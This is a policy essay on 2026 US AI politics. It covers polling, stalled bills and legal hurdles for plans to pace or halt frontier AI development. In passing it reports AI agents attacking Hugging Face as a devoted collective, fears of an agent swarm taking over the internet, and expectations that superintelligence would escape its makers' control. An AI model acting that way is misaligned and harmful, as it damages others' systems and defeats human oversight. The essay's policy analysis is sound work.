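*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports the clearest evidence on AI's salience. In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, AI ranked last among 13 issues they might care about. Bores, who had started a new organisation after his defeat, commissioned the poll and presumably wanted AI to rank higher. The poll followed a summer of hacking incidents and came in the same month as the warnings from AI company employees, so AI did not rank last because nobody had heard the news.

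A list like this may understate AI's influence, since a voter angry about electricity bills or afraid of losing a job might tick "cost of living" or "the economy". Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said after the election that AI had been "a major campaign issue all over the country". He has a good case on data centres, but a weaker one on licensing or limits on training.

Advocacy groups often cite poll questions that don't measure how much AI matters to voters. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that favours regulation, lists a survey in which 76 percent of voters preferred a local candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". The question includes an argument for regulation and omits everything else voters know about a candidate, most importantly the candidate's party.

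### Divisions inside the parties

Republican voters are closer to Democratic voters on AI than to their own leaders. In the AP-NORC poll, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, while Trump opposes slowing it down. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, based on a July survey of 5,154 adults, found that 57 percent of Republicans favoured strict regulation, five points fewer than Democrats. The gap between Republican voters and their leaders is even wider on preemption. Only 20 percent of Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted to bar states from regulating AI, a central aim of the White House and most Republican leaders in Congress.

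Seventy-two percent of Republican voters wanted export controls to keep AI from adversaries, compared with 61 percent of Democrats. A bill that combined safety tests with tighter export controls on China might therefore appeal to more Republicans than safety tests alone, but it would also take away concessions that a president could offer Beijing.

Democrats disagree mostly about how far to go in regulating AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and that Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has also called for a pause. Representative George Whitesides of California argues that Congress has options between doing nothing and banning AI. He has founded a House caucus on AI safety with Don Beyer, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican.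 The moderate new senators from Kansas and Texas will have to decide which of these positions to support.

### Popular measures that stalled

Public support alone is not enough to pass a law. After the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School, about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for nearly all gun sales. In 2013, a proposal to extend the checks to gun shows and online sales won 54 votes in the Senate, six fewer than it needed. Only a small minority of the public opposed it, but many of them voted on that issue alone. Congress passed a narrower gun law nine years later, after another school shooting.

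Even strong support in the Senate may not be enough for a bill to become law. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made social media companies reduce harm to children, but House leaders did not bring it to a vote before that Congress ended.

Congress sometimes acts quickly on technology. In 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and the House passed the bill 409 to 2. That law was narrow, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and large technology companies supported it. A law on frontier models would have none of these advantages unless the president and the developers came to support one.

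So far, AI safety looks more like the cases that stalled. On 29 September, as Quinnipiac was preparing to publish a poll showing 86 percent support for independent safety standards, one senator's objection blocked Mark Warner's AI bill. House leaders had not held votes on eleven other AI bills. Voters may not expect much better, since Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* found in an early 2026 poll that 63 percent lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

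Public opinion has been more effective at blocking legislation than at getting it passed. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative research group, polled voters three times in 2025 on federal preemption of state AI laws and found overwhelming opposition in both parties. Congress refused that year to include preemption in the budget bill and then in the defence bill. Public opinion was only one of the reasons, but blocking a measure takes far fewer votes than passing it, so unfavourable polls can have more effect than favourable ones.

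### The 2028 presidential race

Trump cannot run again, and neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21 percent the Republicans, and 39 percent neither. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. A candidate in either party's primary could therefore run against the current policy, and most Republican voters would agree with a Republican who did so, at least on the speed of AI development.

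Some people are already preparing for the 2028 election. The New York Times covered the launch of Bores's organisation in September as a story about AI safety, Democrats and that election. Leading the Future still has its $20 million, and its donors can easily add more. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 percent of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue, though they may not vote on it themselves.

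Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, thinks change can come only from the presidency. Newsweek reports that he doubts Congress will "ever bite the hand that feeds it" and wants a president who will "break out of this doom loop". He may be too pessimistic about Congress, since AI donors' spending failed in so many midterm races. But he is right that the president's position matters more, particularly for an international agreement, because only a president can open the negotiation. A candidate who promised an agreement in 2028 would have to answer voters who did not trust Beijing to keep it.

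## Plans to slow or halt AI development, set against existing powers

Polls show support both for slowing AI development and for stopping it until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. Detailed plans exist for both. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has outlined a federal law that would slow American frontier developers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, have drafted an international agreement that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. A president could start on parts of either plan under existing law, mostly those concerning research, diplomacy and foreigners.

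### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. Willison (2026) gives a slightly later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

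The signatories asked for the means to slow AI development, a smaller request than a slowdown itself. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI endorsed the letter in similar terms, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development might speed up so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

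Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains in its headline why the employees turned to the government. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each gains by defecting. A company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to those that don't. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the Hugging Face attack had made the company pause training, and he later said that developers "may have to pace" AI while society prepares for it.

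This is the easiest of these proposals for a president to accept because it needs only money and permission. CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories can already study how to measure or verify a slowdown, and American officials could raise the subject in the existing talks with China.

### Amodei's plan for a federal law

Amodei took up the employees' phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about speed: AI had begun to help build its successors much faster, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would allow enough safety research to greatly reduce the danger. He proposed placing outside evaluators in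 companies and coordinating among democracies and their AI companies, then with authoritarian governments.

The follow-up of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns this into an outline for legislation with five principles, which *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks each time they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or an internal training run. Evaluators would work inside each company with about the same access as its employees, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies could not use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one until a waiting period had passed. Regulators could also stop a company from training or deploying a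 model whose capabilities had outgrown its safeguards.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the government be able to "block or deter" the deployment of very dangerous models. By November, Amodei wanted that power to cover training as well, which no existing statute clearly regulates.

The waiting period, the newest idea, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days, which it calls an experiment and may lengthen. It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November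 to January at the earliest, and moved staff from capabilities to safety and security.

Critics who want a halt find this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop because slowing down a little does not help. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working on the next model with the help of the previous one. The longer wait could still provide much of the extra year that Amodei wants.

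### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei has a large financial interest in what Congress does. Anthropic went public 11 days before he published the outline, and its value depends on how its models compare with competitors'. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow down. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself.

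David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar and still advises him, attacks the plan from the other direction. In December, Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported that he called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often through rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. He had been building this argument since September, when he said that companies worried about speed did not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he preferred product liability to government approval. In October he complained that a draft bill written by Anthropic treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier, which would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St. (2026), *Anthropic's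 AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

The October complaint is fair for any fixed threshold, because training at a given scale gets cheaper every year, but Congress could answer it by letting the regulator raise the threshold. The broader charge fits the November outline less well. The rules would apply to Anthropic first, and the waiting period might hurt a market leader more than its rivals, who could catch up while the leader's best model was held back. Amodei also opposes two things that the industry has often wanted. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that states should be free to go further than federal law "in most areas", and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. But a start-up that reached the frontier would face heavy costs for testing and evaluators, many of which Anthropic has already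 paid.

Sacks is right that a single company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic's delay shows. Anthropic delayed for 14 days, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for every company, which suggests a limit to how long a company will delay on its own. An agreement among several companies to slow down is legally riskier, because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

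The Defense Production Act might provide that support without a vote in Congress. One section lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. The government used this section in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A court might doubt that an agreement to slow AI development serves the purposes of a law about production. Still, the section is probably the best existing route to a joint slowdown, if the president supports one.

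So far, pacing in principle has had wider support than this law. Parekh reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's legislative proposals.

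### Sanders's pause and ban

Senator Bernie Sanders went further than Amodei on 23 September, when he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The bill would also halt development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the department would have Cabinet rank.

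Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Sanders argued that "it doesn't take a genius" to decide to slow down.

The length of the pause would depend on the president. A president who opposed it could appoint a secretary to write weak rules quickly, and one who supported it could leave the rules unfinished for years. The bill is only a domestic law, so it would stop American developers but not Chinese ones. That makes it vulnerable to the objection senators raised against Kyoto, unless a president used it to open negotiations.

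### The draft agreement for a halt

In MIRI's plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The plan is meant to solve this problem by binding both countries. The United States and China would lead a coalition, which Scher and colleagues hope nearly every other country will join, and would be the first members of the executive council that runs the agreement.

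The limits on training depend on the total number of computing operations used. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is very strict, at a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times as many operations as the limit would allow. People could still use existing models.

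To check compliance, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues propose doing this with sales records, compulsory reports, power consumption data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide would have to keep it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two standard servers. Running at half their peak speed in a common number format, they would take about two weeks to reach the lower training limit and about four years to reach the upper one. The rule would stop an unmonitored cluster from quickly becoming dangerous, but it would also affect many universities and ordinary businesses.

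Limits on chips would fail if better algorithms kept making training more efficient. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years and could be trained without any monitoring. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that advances general AI capabilities or helps people evade verification, but exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

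Countries that broke the agreement or stayed outside it would first face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. The halt would end only when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous, for example after researchers had succeeded for years in aligning AI with human intentions.

### Clause by clause

In the last column of the table, "statute" means an ordinary bill, which needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. "Agreement" means consent to an international agreement, either by two thirds of the Senate or through another statute. If no agency has the power today, the table lists the agency best placed to receive it.

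| Plan | What it would require | Does an existing statute allow it? | Agency | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | International work on tools for pacing AI | Yes | CAISI, Energy and State Departments | Money |
| Amodei | Risk assessments before training and internal use | Partly; the Defense Production Act lets officials demand information | Commerce Department | Statute |
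| Amodei | Tests, with power to block a release | Only through export law, for access by foreigners | Commerce Department, with CAISI as tester | Statute |
| Amodei | Power to block training that outruns safeguards | No | CAISI or a new regulator | Statute |
| Amodei | Evaluators inside companies | Only if the company agrees | CAISI or licensed private bodies | Statute |
| Amodei | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | No | CAISI or a new regulator | Statute |
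| Amodei | Tighter chip controls on China | Yes | Commerce Department | Nothing, if the president agrees |
| Sanders | A pause, a permanent ban and federal approval | No | A new department | Statute |
| MIRI | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval from 10²² | No | CAISI or a new regulator | Agreement and statute |
| MIRI | Registration of chips and their transfer to monitored sites | Registration perhaps; transfer no | Commerce and Energy Departments | Agreement, statute and money |
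| MIRI | Ongoing inspection of private data centres | No | Commerce and Energy Departments | Agreement and statute |
| MIRI | A ban on research towards superintelligence | No, apart from limits on sharing technology with foreigners | Justice Department and a new regulator | Agreement and statute, which courts might narrow |
| MIRI | Sanctions and export controls on violators | Mostly yes | Treasury and Commerce Departments | Nothing, if the president agrees |
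| MIRI | Force against a foreign project | Disputed | Defense Department | Congress's authorisation, at least for a war |

The halt may need no more votes than Amodei's law. A single statute could approve the agreement with China and give agencies the powers to carry it out, which would take 60 senators instead of the 67 needed for a treaty. It would also satisfy the 1961 law on arms limits, which allows legislation in place of a treaty. Senators might still insist on a treaty for a commitment this large. Either plan would need four Republican votes, but they would be far harder to win for the halt.

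Several of Amodei's requests have close counterparts in the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI limit the growth of AI capabilities. Even if the act passed, CAISI would need enough staff to use these powers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a scheme in which CAISI must test each model before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI misses a deadline. Developers could then release untested models whenever CAISI fell behind. Amodei's version avoids this problem if a model has to wait for its test, but a slow regulator would then delay companies with no safety benefit.

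MIRI's thresholds would have to fall as algorithms improved, which raises a different legal problem. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol as if they were American law. A decision by the US-Chinese council to lower the thresholds might similarly not bind American companies. Congress could authorise a regulator in advance to adopt lower thresholds within a stated range, or it could vote on each change, which would be slow.

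The ban on research would face the hardest constitutional test. Federal law already restricts information about nuclear weapons, even when private citizens work it out themselves. In 1979 a federal judge used that law to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the restriction is constitutional. A ban on running certain experiments would be easier to defend than a ban on publishing or discussing ideas about them.

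### An inspection, from signature to enforcement

Verifying the halt depends on access to chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access at first, until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring inside the chips. If a president agreed to this with China, the first inspection could be at a privately owned data centre in Texas.

Before inspectors can enter a site under an agreement the president has signed, Congress must approve the agreement and pass a statute that requires owners to register their chips, authorises entry, protects confidential information and sets penalties. It must also appropriate money. The agency then writes regulations, hires people who understand AI hardware and plans how to choose sites. A similar process took over ten years for an earlier agreement on nuclear inspections, a protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The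 United States signed it in 1998, the Senate consented in 2004, Congress passed the implementing statute in 2006, and the protocol took effect in 2009.

The owner may refuse the inspector entry. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors needed a warrant if the owner objected. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency does not have to suspect a crime, only to show that it chose the site under a neutral plan. A few industries with a long history of close regulation get less protection, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Data centres would probably not qualify soon. The agreement with China could not waive the owner's rights either, because the Court held in *Reid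 v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional protections.

A warrant for a visit would not let an inspector stay permanently. Congress could allow this by requiring a licence for any large cluster, with permanent inspection as a condition. Federal inspectors already work full time at nuclear power plants on that basis.

A licence would also help with claims under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto it for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The majority added that ordinary safety inspections, and access as a reasonable condition of a permit, would generally not count as takings. An American safety inspector would fit those exceptions better than a Chinese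 one. Congress addressed a similar worry in 1998 by letting companies sue the United States if international chemical weapons inspectors took their property.

Trade secrets can also be property. If an inspector copied a model's weights or a training method and a competitor obtained them, the owner would have a strong claim for compensation. Monitoring that could distinguish training from ordinary use without reading the data would reduce that risk.

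If the government took possession of privately owned chips and moved them to a government site, it would probably have to pay the owners. A ban on using the chips for large training runs is easier to defend. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Under a training ban, owners of AI chips could still earn money by running existing models. A halt lasting decades would be much harder to defend. The Constitution would not forbid it, but the government might owe very large sums in compensation, given how much the largest AI companies are spending on infrastructure.

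If the owner still refuses after a judge issues the warrant, the agency can ask for fines, a contempt order or the loss of the licence. The owner can appeal, and a court may suspend the inspection while it decides. A delay of a few days might give the owner enough time to delete records of a forbidden training run. China could also cite the delay to justify slow access to its own data centres. Owners there have no comparable protection from the state, but officials may have secrets to protect. Congress could assign a special court to shorten the process, and require owners to preserve their records as soon as an inspector arrives.

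Military and intelligence sites would be even harder to inspect. The nuclear protocol let the United States exclude activities important to national security. If an AI agreement gave both countries the same exclusion, neither China nor the United States could check the data centres in the other country that probably worry it most.

### Planning for present politics or for a crisis

Scher and colleagues concede that "there is not yet political will" for their agreement, but argue that leaders should have a plan ready in case they become frightened enough to want one. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about the employees' letter. He expects that if nobody does the groundwork, governments will either fail to coordinate or use much worse methods.

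People who prefer to work within present politics also have good reasons. Legislators have little time, and advocates who make an unacceptable demand may lose the chance to be heard on a more acceptable one. A rule on incident reports could give officials useful information in 2027, while a treaty drafted for a crisis would do nothing if the crisis never came. Amodei partly agrees, calling a pause "infeasible", although his own plan has no majority yet.

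Even a modest plan could fail in 2026. Mark Warner cut his bill down as far as he thought possible, and a single objection stopped it. The export controls on Anthropic, the accord and the announcements with China did happen, and none of them required a vote in Congress. Current politics was also a poor guide to politics a few months later. In 2025 the administration opposed burdening developers, but by June 2026 it had forced one of them to withdraw its best models.

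There is better evidence that a crisis can help a plan that was prepared beforehand. In August 1962, American and British negotiators proposed two draft treaties, one banning all nuclear tests and the other banning only some. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban in August 1963, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19 the next month. In 2008, Treasury officials sketched ways to rescue the banks five months before Lehman Brothers failed. After the failure, the House rejected the rescue plan, but Congress authorised $700 billion four days later, less than three weeks after Lehman failed.

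But the crisis of 1962 did not lead to a complete ban on nuclear tests, largely because the governments could not agree on inspections inside the Soviet Union, while each could detect tests in the air from outside. MIRI's agreement relies on the kind of access that governments could not agree on even then. A similar scare over AI might more easily lead to a ban on some visible use of AI than to inspections inside data centres.

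A crisis can also push a country to go faster. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Congress created NASA and expanded spending on science education within a year. An accident at an American laboratory might persuade Congress to slow AI development, but a sudden Chinese breakthrough or a cyberattack using a Chinese model would more likely increase support for racing.

The summer of 2026 was a small test of the theory. The hacking incidents changed what several chief executives said about speed. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that legislators were more willing to regulate, but that there might be no quick path to a law. Trump called the most serious fears a hoax, and Congress passed nothing. This may be because the harm was too small, or because the president did not want a law, whereas Kennedy wanted a test ban and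 George W. Bush wanted the bank rescue. Both reasons probably mattered, so preparing for a crisis also means preparing for a president who is willing to use it to get a law passed.

Plans for AI go out of date faster than plans for banks. MIRI's thresholds are based on 2025 training efficiency, and Scher and colleagues concede that algorithmic progress or the spread of chips could make the agreement unworkable. They therefore propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political will grows. Some of the early work overlaps with Amodei's plan. Evaluators inside companies and better records of where chips are would help verify either a slowdown or a halt. A draft American statute on inspections, with rules for warrants and compensation, would save time in a crisis without committing anyone beforehand.

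The two plans conflict more over China. Amodei wants to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three chip bills for the annual defence law. MIRI's plan needs China to help run the agreement, and its export controls are aimed mainly at countries outside the agreement. If Congress wrote strict controls on China into law, a president would have less to offer China in exchange for a halt.

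### Whether a halt would be desirable

Amodei would oppose a halt even if it were politically possible, because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

The first reason is strong against Sanders's domestic pause but weaker against an agreement that also stops China, where it depends on verification. If China could hide a large project, a halt would give it time to catch up or take the lead, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose its present advantage under their agreement. They consider a secret project less dangerous than an open race, partly because they expect any superintelligence built soon to escape its makers' control, whichever country builds it.

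The disagreement over benefits is partly about how large they would be. MIRI would preserve existing models and encourage specialised ones for uses such as medicine, so a halt would not end medical research with AI. But it would give up whatever more capable general systems could have discovered. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If his forecast is right, a halt lasting decades would lead to many preventable deaths. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify accepting that loss.

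The remaining question is whether developers can learn to control AI while continuing to improve it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too simple to study for signs of deception or dangerous independence, while today's offer "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a reason to slow down now, but it would also be a reason to stop for a while, since researchers could study the present models without building stronger ones. Scher and colleagues expect controlling AI to be much harder. They doubt that developers can safely hand the problem to AI systems, because those systems would have to be trustworthy first. No experiment has settled which view is right, and a government might have to choose between the plans before one does.

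A halt would also require the state to watch chips and researchers for a very long time, and a later government could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would concentrate power far more. They suggest narrow authority, shared control among countries and public transparency as safeguards. Congress could also make the powers expire unless a later Congress renewed them. That would make abuse less likely, but China would also know when the American commitment might end.
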